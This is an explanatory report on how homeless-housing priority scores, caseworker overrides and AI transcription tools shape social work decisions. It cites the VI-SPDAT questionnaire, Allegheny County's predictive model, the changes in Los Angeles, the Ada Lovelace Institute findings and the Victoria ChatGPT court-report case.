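The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) requires Continuums of Care, the regional bodies that receive its main homelessness grants, to use a shared process called coordinated entry. In Allegheny County, people experiencing homelessness contact a central office called the Allegheny Link, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026). Staff assess each person, and a score from 1 to 10 helps set the person's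 place on the housing list. When a unit becomes free, the county's homeless resource coordinator refers someone from the top of the list. If the score doesn't fit what a person has told staff, staff can discuss the person at a case conference, which can change the order.

The most intensive help is permanent supportive housing, which has no time limit and offers services to people with disabilities. Rapid rehousing pays part of the rent for a limited period. In 2019, about 800 units in Allegheny's long-term programs became available, and more than 2,000 eligible households were assessed.

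Workers can also depart from the score in less visible ways. An assessor chooses how to explain a question and when to repeat an assessment. The coordinator decides whether a person meets the rules for a particular unit. If someone seems unready to accept an offer, workers can offer the unit to the next household.

### Who moves down when somebody moves up?

Suppose five people are waiting for two supportive apartments. The figures are invented, and in practice nobody would know the chances of harm this precisely.

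| Person | Score | Chance of serious harm without an apartment | Chance with an apartment | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10 | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Walter | 9 | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| Denise | 8 | 45% | 25% | 20 points |
| Luis | 7 | 65% | 30% | 35 points |
| Carl | 4 | 20% | 15% | 5 points |

Luis has a score of only 7 because no record shows yet that he recently stopped going to dialysis. If the coordinator follows the scores, Ruth and Walter get the apartments. If the same list came up 100 times, that choice would prevent 45 cases of serious harm (15 + 30).

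A caseworker who knows about the dialysis persuades the case conference to put Luis first. Ruth is now second and Walter gets nothing. This order prevents 50 cases in total. The caseworker was right about Luis, but most of the gain is lost because Luis displaced Walter, who would have benefited almost as much. If Luis had displaced Ruth instead, the total would have been 65. If a caseworker had persuaded the conference to put Denise first, Denise would also have displaced Walter, and the total would have fallen to 35.

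An override therefore helps overall only if the person who moves up would benefit more than the person who loses the unit. A caseworker who speaks for one client at a conference may know nothing about the other person. The scores don't show who would benefit more either because, like Austria's jobseeker model, they estimate a person's prospects, not how much help would improve those prospects.

### A questionnaire that workers can steer

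For years, the Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT) was the most common way to produce these rankings. Two consulting groups released it in 2013, and Los Angeles County adopted it that year, according to The Markup's *How We Investigated L.A.'s Homelessness Scoring System* (2023). A case manager reads the questions aloud and adds up points for the answers. The 2015 version for single adults, by OrgCode and Community Solutions, has a maximum score of 17.

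| Part of the form | Maximum points | Example of an answer that earns a point |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | 60 or older |
| Housing history | 2 | Homeless for at least a year |
| Risks | 4 | Four or more contacts with emergency services in six months |
| Daily life and relationships | 4 | Trouble meeting basic needs such as bathing or getting food |
| Health | 6 | Physical illness, mental illness and substance use together |

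A total of 0 to 3 means no housing help, 4 to 7 means an assessment for rapid rehousing, and 8 or more means an assessment for permanent supportive housing.

Suppose a man has 7 points and remembers three contacts with emergency services. A careful case manager may ask about ambulances and remind him of a fourth, which would bring him to 8. A case manager who knows the scoring could also hint that one more contact would help. The form would look the same either way, as with the SDM checklist and Poland's jobseeker profiles. Coaching puts the clients of case managers who don't do it at a disadvantage, since everyone is competing for the same housing units.

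Clients may also disclose too little. The questions cover drug use, sexual trauma and domestic violence, and a stranger often asks them while the client is in crisis. The Los Angeles Times' *Black and Latino homeless people rank lower on L.A.'s housing priority list* (2023) describes Chantel Jones, a Black woman whose case manager asked whether she used drugs or had talked to the police after witnessing a crime. Someone who distrusts officials has good reason to answer no, and each such answer can lower their priority.

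*Reliability and Validity of the VI-SPDAT in Real-World Implementation* (Brown et al., 2018) found that the tool's reliability was weak and that its scores did not significantly predict who would return to homeless services. Cronley's *Invisible Intersectionality*, published online in 2020, found racial bias in the scores. In *VI-SPDAT will no longer be used*, Hennepin County, Minnesota, cites a C4 Innovations study that concluded the tool "unfairly favors white people over people of color." The county also considered the questions needlessly traumatizing. OrgCode announced around the end of 2020 that it would phase out the tool.

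A lower average score for Black clients doesn't alone prove bias, because they might face less danger on average. A research team led by Eric Rice tested for bias in Los Angeles by comparing scores with later psychiatric holds, emergency visits, jail stays, continued homelessness and deaths. According to an article reposted by the blogger plawiuk (2024), Black clients were 6 percent more likely than white clients to get a score that was too low for what happened to them, and Latino clients were 3 percent more likely. Jail stays are a questionable measure of need because they partly reflect where the police make arrests, but this problem applies much less to deaths.

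### Allegheny's score from county records

In August 2020 Allegheny replaced the questionnaire with the Allegheny Housing Assessment, a predictive risk model that draws on the same data warehouse as the county's child welfare tool. Most applicants no longer answer questions that affect their score, so a worker can't coach them.

Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026) describes the current version, in use since August 2025. Four models each estimate the chance that a person who doesn't get housing will experience a different harm within a year. The county converts the estimates into points and uses the total to produce the score from 1 to 10. A top result from the homelessness model earns 15 points, as many as top results from the other three combined.

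The table compares the AUCs of the questionnaire and both versions of the model. The last two columns show how often each harm occurred among people who scored 10 on the new version and among all applicants in the data.

| Harm within a year | VI-SPDAT | 2020 model | 2025 model | People scoring 10 | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health hospital stay | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 29% | 12% |
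| Four or more emergency room visits | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 46% | 24% |
| Jail booking | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 39% | 16% |
| Shelter stay or street outreach | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 58% | 32% |

Both versions beat the questionnaire on these measures, but the 2020 model was barely better than chance at identifying who would still be homeless. For about five years, the county ranked people for housing with a score that was a poor measure of their need for it. Caseworkers in those years could reasonably object that a high-scoring client would soon find housing without help while a lower-scoring one would not. That objection is weaker now, though about four in ten people with a score of 10 had no recorded homelessness in the following year. Some of them may have left the county or died.

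The county also had to deal with selective labels. People with high scores tend to get housing, so the county could not observe what would have happened to them without it. The developers fitted the new models only to people who had not received housing, and gave extra weight to those who resembled people who had received it. They estimated who was likely to receive housing from the earlier scores, membership in priority groups and the identity of the caseworker. Including the caseworker suggests the county thought that who handles a case might affect who gets housing.

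As in child welfare, reweighting can't correct for what staff know but never record, so good overrides can make later scores worse. If case conferences reliably find homes for people like Luis, those people drop out of the data used to fit the next model, and that model will underestimate the danger to others like him.

#### People with thin records

The county estimates that it lacks enough data to score about 5 percent of applicants. These applicants take an alternative assessment, which asks about things like debts, recent emergency room visits and nights in jail. The developers chose the VI-SPDAT questions that best predicted the original three harms, and left out 39 that staff did not want to ask.

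This assessment also gives a score from 1 to 10, but it predicts future homelessness only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.55). People who have just moved to the county are therefore ranked on the same list as everyone else using a poor measure of future homelessness, a risk that makes up half of the other applicants' scores. These newcomers have the strongest case for a conference. Staff can call one whenever a score seems wrong, but the county's FAQ gives no figures for how often they do so or how often a conference changes the order of the list.

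Having few records usually helps a family at the child welfare hotline, but it can keep a person on the housing list from getting an apartment, particularly if they have avoided public agencies.

#### Race, sex and the score

Allegheny County commissioned Eticas' *Algorithmic Audit of the predictive system for risk of homelessness* (2020) before launch, and the audit examined the original model for bias. The county says the auditors had few concerns, but they recommended checking whether the model was more likely to underestimate risk for women than for men. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2020) acknowledged the recommendation in its response.

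The 2025 update reduced women's share of single applicants with a score of 10 from 30 to 23 percent, because men are more likely to remain homeless. Losing nearly a quarter of their share is a substantial change for women, although the county concluded that the update "does not substantially shift" who gets housing. The model also doesn't predict domestic violence. The county reserves some beds for victims, but this helps only those who tell staff about the abuse.

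The county's documents conflict on whether the homelessness model uses race. The FAQ says it doesn't, but the methodology report lists race and ethnicity among 30 demographic variables that the developers considered, and 29 of those went into the model. If the list is accurate, the model uses race, ethnicity or both. NC Balance of State Continuum of Care's *Coordinated Assessment Exchange* (2017) says federal rules forbid prioritizing households by membership in a protected class, including a particular disability or diagnosis. The county should clarify which document is right.

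None of these tests shows whether the new ranking prevents more harm than the old one. In an early check, people whose predicted risk was in the top tenth were about twice as likely as the rest to die within a year. This is good evidence that the model identifies people in danger, but it doesn't show that giving them an apartment would have prevented their deaths.

### Whom do caseworkers help when they depart from the pattern?

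The best evidence on discretion in housing comes from a period when no formula assigned people to programs. In *Discretionary Trees*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023) inferred simple rules from caseworkers' decisions and compared the decisions with those rules.

The method uses decision trees, which sort households with a few yes-or-no questions. For example, a tree might sort households by whether they include children, then by whether a parent has a disability. If most households with the same answers went to transitional housing, a temporary program with services, the tree predicts transitional housing for that group. The prediction represents what a typical caseworker would do, and the researchers treat a decision that differs from it as discretion.

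Caseworkers mostly used discretion for households that would seem less vulnerable. When they gave such households more intensive help than the rule predicted, the estimated benefit was significantly larger than if they had chosen households at random. The households they gave less intensive help than predicted had no matching loss. Pokharel and colleagues take this as a sign that caseworkers were using their knowledge to improve outcomes.

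This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that workers can improve on a score, because these caseworkers had no displayed score to override. Some of what looks like discretion may also have been luck, such as a vacancy on the right day. And choosing better than chance is a low standard when the real alternative is choosing the next person on the list. In the example above, the average reduction in harm across the five people is 21 points. Moving Luis up easily beats that average, but the gain is small if Walter loses his place.

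Caseworkers seldom departed from the pattern for the most vulnerable households, so the study also provides little evidence about cases like Ruth's, in which a worker might doubt that a person with a very high score would benefit.

*Budgeting Discretion* (2026) uses similar trees to study how caseworkers choose between emergency shelter, which is the default, and scarce transitional housing. It also considers timing, because a caseworker who gives the last available unit to someone today can't offer it to a person in greater danger next week. Holding the unit may therefore be sensible even when today's client would clearly benefit from it.

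In San Antonio, Close to Home's *Homelink Resource Placement Index Scoring Update*, a notice of changes due in April 2026, requires trained assessors to add their own rating of each client and a written justification. Supervisors can then compare ratings between workers, which is hard to do with answers that clients were coached to give. But a generous assessor can still move clients ahead of those who have a strict assessor.

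In *Street-Level AI* (2025), Pokharel and colleagues also tested whether large language models could make these judgments. They used real data on people seeking homelessness services and ran the models locally to protect confidentiality. The rankings changed from one run to the next, differed between models and often disagreed with existing vulnerability scores. When the models compared two people at a time, however, their choices were broadly similar to those of ordinary members of the public. Newer models may be more consistent, but agreement with the public is still weak evidence that models can rank people well, because the public doesn't know who benefits most from housing either.

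### What workers and unhoused people want from the score

In *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023) asked county workers, service providers and unhoused people about a housing prioritization tool already in use. The researchers used unfinished comic strips to explain each choice behind the tool, such as what it should predict and which data it should use, and participants helped complete the stories.

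Participants without technical training gave specific criticisms of the tool's goal, data and use. These criticisms matter for discretion because a caseworker can correct a score for one client but can't change what the tool predicts. If workers keep overriding scores because they think the tool measures the wrong thing, the agency should reconsider the tool's goal. Allegheny eventually did something like this when it added future homelessness to its model.

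In discussions with Allegheny County before the launch, some clients asked to understand their position on the waiting list. The county replied that a score doesn't correspond to a fixed place, since the order can change daily as others join, and that it was considering how to share such information better. Clients who lose a place at a case conference will probably never find out that this happened.

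### Los Angeles loosens the ranking and replaces the form

The Markup's *L.A.'s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing* (2023) found that Black and Latino people received lower priority scores than white people. The Markup's *L.A. Is Changing How It Scores Vulnerability of Unhoused People* (2024) reports that a city council member then introduced a motion citing the investigation.

The Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA), which ran the system, reduced the importance of the score. People with the highest scores used to come first. Under the new policy, anyone who scored at least 8 out of 17 could get priority, depending on other factors, according to a Markup article reposted by MEXC. This gives staff much more room to choose among people who score 8 to 17, but it doesn't help people whose guarded answers add up to 7. Research on false negatives suggests that such people are a large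 part of the problem.

Los Angeles has since replaced the questionnaire for adults. A flyer for the April 2026 *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* describes a revised 19-item form meant to assess a person's vulnerability to harm while homeless. A shorter and better-worded form may get franker answers, but an assessor still asks the questions, so workers can presumably coach clients on this form too. LAHSA does not appear to have published results by race from actual use of the new form.

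Control of the system is also changing. HUD announced on June 11, 2026, that it would suspend all funding to LAHSA and the Los Angeles Continuum of Care. Schrank (2026) reported in *LA regional homeless authority bows out of federal roles* that LAHSA gave up its federal roles in September. In October, the Continuum of Care's members voted to have Los Angeles County manage the region's homelessness data, according to *LA Region Homeless Entity Awards LA County as Data Lead* (2026).

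In a statement carried by Newsroom America the next day, the mayor's office announced a tentative agreement that would let the city of Los Angeles decide who moves into supportive housing that it funds. If the city favors people within its borders, someone elsewhere in the county could wait longer despite a higher score. That political decision would override the ranking for thousands of people at once, far more than any caseworker could.

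### Federal rules leave more to local choice

In 2016, HUD advised communities to fill permanent supportive housing in a set order, starting with people who had been homeless for a long time and had the most severe needs. HUD's *Withdrawal of Notice on Prioritizing Persons Experiencing Chronic Homelessness* (2025) ended that guidance in November. Coordinated entry and the 2017 rules against discrimination remain mandatory.

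HUD guidance of June 16, 2026, reproduced in the Regional Task Force on Homelessness' *New HUD Guidance* (2026), allows communities to rewrite their priorities to suit local needs. It also allows them to offer a unit to the next household instead of holding it empty indefinitely for someone who hasn't accepted it. This keeps units from sitting empty while people sleep outside, but it also makes the caseworker's judgment of who is "not yet ready" more important. A person with severe mental illness may need many visits before agreeing to move, and a busy worker could skip that person without disputing the score.

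HUD also tried to shift money toward temporary housing through its June 2026 funding notice, which reserved $1.3 billion for new projects, with priority for transitional housing and services. The National Alliance to End Homelessness, an advocacy group that opposed the notice, reports in *FY2026 Continuum of Care Competition NOFO Information* (2026) that new transitional housing would have had to engage most residents in at least 20 hours a week of services, activities or work. Caseworkers filling those units would have had a reason to pass over the people with the highest scores, who may be least able to meet that requirement.

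A federal judge ruled against the notice in August, but an appeals court let HUD proceed temporarily in September, according to NACo's *HUD releases funding opportunity for Continuum of Care Program*. On November 20, a Rhode Island judge blocked the changes again. In the National Homelessness Law Center's *Court strikes down Trump administration's homelessness policies for the fourth time* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers say the changes would have forced at least 97,000 formerly homeless people out of their housing. Many of them would presumably have returned to coordinated entry, where caseworkers would have had to rank them against everyone already waiting.

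## What happens to professional judgment when AI drafts the case record?

A risk score gives a caseworker one result to accept or reject. Many social workers now also use AI transcription tools, which turn a recorded conversation into a draft case note or assessment for the worker to edit. The draft may not recommend anything, but managers, judges and later caseworkers rely on the finished record to make decisions.

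### From a conversation to a signed record

The worker records a visit or meeting. Speech recognition software transcribes the audio, and a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, summarizes the transcript. Some tools also arrange the summary under the headings of the agency's forms. The worker then edits the draft, approves it and copies it into the case file. Some workers prefer not to record families and instead dictate their notes to the tool afterwards.

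Suppose a social worker visits a mother and her six-year-old son. The mother says the boy's violent father "doesn't stay here now, except some Fridays." The table shows an error that could occur at each step.

| Step | Possible error |
|---|---|
| Recording | The boy freezes when his mother mentions his father, but the audio captures only a pause |
| Speech recognition | The software mishears the mother's accent and writes "does stay here now" |
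| Summary | "The father no longer stays at the home," with no mention of Fridays |
| Draft assessment | The father's absence appears under "family strengths" |
| Editing and approval | The worker reads the draft that evening, finds it plausible and approves it |

An error in the summary can cause another in the draft assessment. If the summary leaves out the Fridays, the assessment can present the father's absence as a strength and still match the summary. To find the mistake, the worker would have to go back to the transcript or remember what the mother said.

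Workers who write their own notes also forget things, and a tool can help with that. In *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, Joung, Nam and colleagues describe a trial in which four South Korean social workers used an AI tool for two weeks in home care for older people. The workers said it brought up information they had missed during interviews. The trial was tiny, but it suggests comparing AI drafts with a busy worker's notes rather than with a perfect record.

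### Why correcting a draft is harder than overriding a score

A screener who disagrees with a score of 17 is responding to a single number, and the agency can store the score, the decision and the reason. A worker reviewing an AI draft has to find each mistake in pages of fluent text, and may fix one but miss another. Unless the agency keeps the original draft, nobody can later see what the worker changed, so the agency can't calculate an equivalent of an override rate.

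Omissions are especially hard to catch because there is no wrong sentence to question. The worker has to remember the Fridays to notice that they are missing, and remembering them gets harder with every visit made before reading the draft. The worker also has to add what the microphone couldn't pick up, such as the boy's expression.

Writing an assessment also makes a worker decide which facts matter. An AI draft suggests which ones do before the worker has thought about it. Douglas County's screening teams avoid a similar problem by discussing each referral before they open the score. A social worker could spend a few minutes after a visit writing down the main concerns and a tentative conclusion, then compare the draft with those notes. This would especially help with catching omissions, though it would use up some of the time the tool saves.

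### How many workers use these tools, and how much time do they save?

*Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports that 85 UK local authorities used the same AI transcription tool in 2025. Social Work England's *The emerging use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in social work* summarizes research the regulator commissioned in 2025, including a survey of 155 social workers. Forty percent had used AI at their employer's direction, and 24 percent had used generative AI without their employer's direction. The sample is small, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. *As AI Moves Into Therapy, Social Workers are Racing to Set Limits* (Lloyd, 2026) describes a national survey in the United States in which many social workers said they already used AI in their work, including for documentation.

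AI drafting is appealing because it could reduce the time social workers spend on paperwork. Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025), a report for England's Department for Education, cites a survey of 350 social workers who worked an average of 45 hours a week, with 29 spent on a computer or paperwork and 11 face to face with families.

The largest claims about time saved come from vendors, councils and ministers. The trade press article *How Microsoft AI Can Save 225,000 Social Care Hours Annually* (Potter, 2026) credits Microsoft's tools with saving that many hours a year at Lancashire County Council. The press release *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026) reports that a pilot in Swindon cut administrative time by 63 percent, and that writing up an adult care assessment took 1.5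 hours instead of 4. The release doesn't say who evaluated the pilot or how many workers took part.

The Swindon pilot also cut the average assessment conversation from 90 minutes to 30. The government presents this as a benefit, but it means workers spend an hour less talking with each person they assess. Unless they spend that hour with the person in some other way, the result conflicts with the promise that AI will allow more time for care.

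Dumfries and Galloway, a Scottish council, reports that a pilot of an AI transcription tool in its adult protection team saved up to nine hours a week per worker. The figure comes from the council's own data and staff reports, and its service director, Stephen Morgan, gave it in a CELCIS webinar, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* The council trained 1,100 staff and let them decide whether to use the tool, and about 300 now use it regularly. Morgan plans to repeat an earlier study of how staff spend their time, which should give better evidence than the pilot.

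There is less independent evidence. Social workers told researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that the tools saved them from an occasional two or three minutes to half their time on documents. These are self-reports from a small group. Parker, an associate director at the institute, says there are no independent, systematic evaluations comparing the tools, so nobody has a reliable estimate of the average saving.

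### What did the Ada Lovelace Institute find?

The institute published its research in February 2026. Its researchers interviewed 39 people across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025. Most were social workers who had used AI transcription. The others included outside experts and managers who bought or evaluated the tools.

The social workers were mostly enthusiastic. Some said they were working normal hours for the first time in years, and others said they paid more attention to families because they weren't taking notes. Some neurodivergent and disabled staff found the tools especially helpful.

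Even the enthusiasts had seen errors. One draft said that a person had described suicidal thoughts, which nobody had mentioned in the conversation. The social worker noticed and deleted the claim. Other drafts contained the wrong names, or mentioned the weather or a pet when the important subject was how the parents' arguments distressed their child. One worker called a tool's language about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

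Workers differed greatly in how they checked drafts. Some skimmed them for two minutes before pasting them into the file, while others went through them line by line and saved no time. According to Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, nobody said that errors had reached their own finished records, but people had seen likely AI errors in their colleagues' work. Some of those interviewed had probably missed errors too, though the institute may have happened to interview unusually careful workers.

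The interviews can't show how often errors reach case files, and councils' own figures seldom help because councils mostly evaluate the tools by time saved. To measure errors, an agency could have an independent reviewer compare a random sample of approved records with the recordings, looking for omissions as well as inventions. It would need to do the same with some records written without the tool to find out whether the tool had made the files better or worse.

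### Invented speech and milder words for women

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's Whisper speech recognition system in 2023. About 1 percent of its transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38 percent of these inventions included harmful content, such as references to violence. Inventions were more common in recordings with long silences, which is a concern for interviews with frightened children.

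Those rates don't apply to current tools. Parker (2025), in *Transcribing trust*, says newer models have made speech recognition far more accurate. But the Ada Lovelace interviews included reports of invented text from tools in use well after Koenecke's tests. Even with a perfect transcript, the language model could have added the false report of suicidal thoughts while summarizing.

A summary can also mislead without containing invented facts. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) had language models summarize real case notes about 617 people receiving adult social care. The models summarized each person's notes twice, once as if the person were a man and once as if they were a woman. Everything else was the same, so any consistent difference between the summaries came from the model's treatment of gender.

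Google's Gemma model described men's health problems more often and more bluntly than women's. A summary might say that a man "is disabled" but that a woman "has health needs." Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference on the study's measures, so the bias is not inevitable, and a council could test for it before buying a tool. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* notes that it is unclear which models councils use. Both models are older than today's, so the study is more useful for its testing method than as a guide to current products.

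A social worker would have little chance of noticing this bias. "She has health needs" is true, and the worker never sees how the model would have described a man with the same needs. Checking each draft carefully can't reliably solve a problem that only shows up across many of them. Yet the milder wording could affect how much care somebody gets if a manager uses the summary to decide.

### The doll in the court report

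The best-documented failure happened in Victoria, Australia, where a child protection worker used ChatGPT to help write a court report in about September 2023. The state's information commissioner (OVIC) gives the details in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024).

The case concerned a young child whose parents were charged with sexual offences, though not against the child. A court had already removed the child under interim orders, and the report was meant to help the court decide what protection the child needed. The report recorded that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes, but later cited the same doll as a strength because the parents had provided "age-appropriate toys."

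The worker's team manager reviewed and approved the report. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, a department lawyer noticed its strange language and weak risk assessment. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one. The mistake did not change any decision about the child.

The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and make the writing more professional, but claimed to have removed names and checked the output. OVIC concluded that the worker had probably entered names and other personal information, disclosing it to OpenAI. Colleagues said they had seen the worker enter clients' names while demonstrating the tool. They had known about the worker's use of ChatGPT for at least three or four months.

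The department then reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year and found signs of possible ChatGPT use in 100. The count is uncertain because reviewers struggled to tell AI text from the unit's ordinary poor work and sometimes disagreed. They judged that none of the other cases had the same potential effect on the assessment of risk.

One suspect passage described a family home with mildew "creeping up the walls" and overflowing trash cans. OVIC doesn't say which details the worker observed. If ChatGPT added any of them, the record contained invented evidence against the parents, whereas the mistake about the doll had favored them.

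In October 2023 the department told staff not to enter client information into public AI tools, but it couldn't see what they typed. Nearly 900 employees, about 13 percent of the workforce, visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. When the department later asked them for examples of safe use, ten replied.

OVIC decided that written guidance was not enough for child protection. In September 2024 it ordered the department to tell child protection staff not to use such tools. The department also had to block 15 named products, watch for new ones and prevent staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot. The order required these technical controls until November 5, 2026, but set no end date for the instruction to staff. The department accepted that it had breached privacy rules but maintained that this was an isolated incident.

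OVIC acknowledged that better models might justify a different policy. Today's models would probably be less likely to praise the parents for the doll, but a better model doesn't stop a worker from sending confidential information to an outside company. Better writing could also make mistakes harder to catch, since odd language helped alert the lawyer. Dumfries and Galloway asks managers to ensure that records don't look AI-generated, which may make the records more personal but also removes a sign that they might contain AI mistakes.

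### Who is responsible for checking?

Guidance generally makes the worker responsible for the final record. In Dumfries and Galloway, social workers must edit every AI-generated note and take responsibility for it. Social Work England reports that many survey respondents also thought workers should answer for the accuracy of their records. But it found that in practice it was not always clear whether the worker, the manager or the software's developer was responsible.

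Britain's Department for Education published *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), non-statutory guidance for children's and adults' services in England, on November 20. According to the accompanying press release, it sets out principles on governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight. Isabelle Trowler, the department's chief social worker, said that organizations must take responsibility for governing and supporting the use of AI. This is important because a worker can't test a product for gender bias or decide how many cases the team takes on.

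Professional bodies elsewhere are also responding. In October 2026, Ontario's regulator, the OCSWSSW, published *Practice Notes* (2026) after social workers asked it about AI. In the American survey that Lloyd describes, most social workers wanted clearer ethical guidelines, stronger client protections and more training. In England, 86 percent of recent graduates in Social Work England's survey said their courses had not prepared them to use AI in practice.

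Consent is another difficulty. Social workers told Social Work England's researchers that asking permission to record was fairly simple unless the person was vulnerable or lacked the capacity to decide. The Ada Lovelace interviewees described children who disliked being recorded because of past police interviews, and said they wouldn't use the tools with someone who had paranoia. Parents under investigation may also feel unable to refuse, as many do when a caseworker asks to enter their home. Consent means little unless the worker is willing to take notes by hand and doesn't hold a refusal against the family.

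People also care whether somebody checks the result. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) examines public attitudes to these tools. In an experiment that Meers described at the CELCIS webinar, carers in England read about a care assessment in which the social worker took notes by hand, used AI and checked the summary, or used AI with no mention of a check. Ratings were much lower when no check was mentioned. With a check, AI scored higher than handwritten notes on transparency but lower on privacy and on treating the person as an individual.

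The carers weren't told how thorough the check was, and its thoroughness makes a large difference to a worker's week. Suppose a social worker records six visits a week, and each takes 90 minutes to write up by hand, or 20 minutes to edit from an AI draft plus the time needed to check it for errors.

| Time spent checking each draft | Time saved per visit | Time saved per week |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 68 minutes | 6.8 hours |
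| 60 minutes | 10 minutes | 1 hour |

An agency that expects to save almost seven hours a week has therefore assumed that its workers will skim the drafts, and if it raises caseloads to match, they will have to. It can reasonably ask workers to check everything carefully only if it leaves them time to do so. Some councils avoid part of the problem by banning AI transcription in statutory work, while others allow it if the worker reviews the draft and the person consents. A middle course would be to use the tools freely for internal meetings, where mistakes usually matter less, and require a full check against the transcript for any record that could reach a court.
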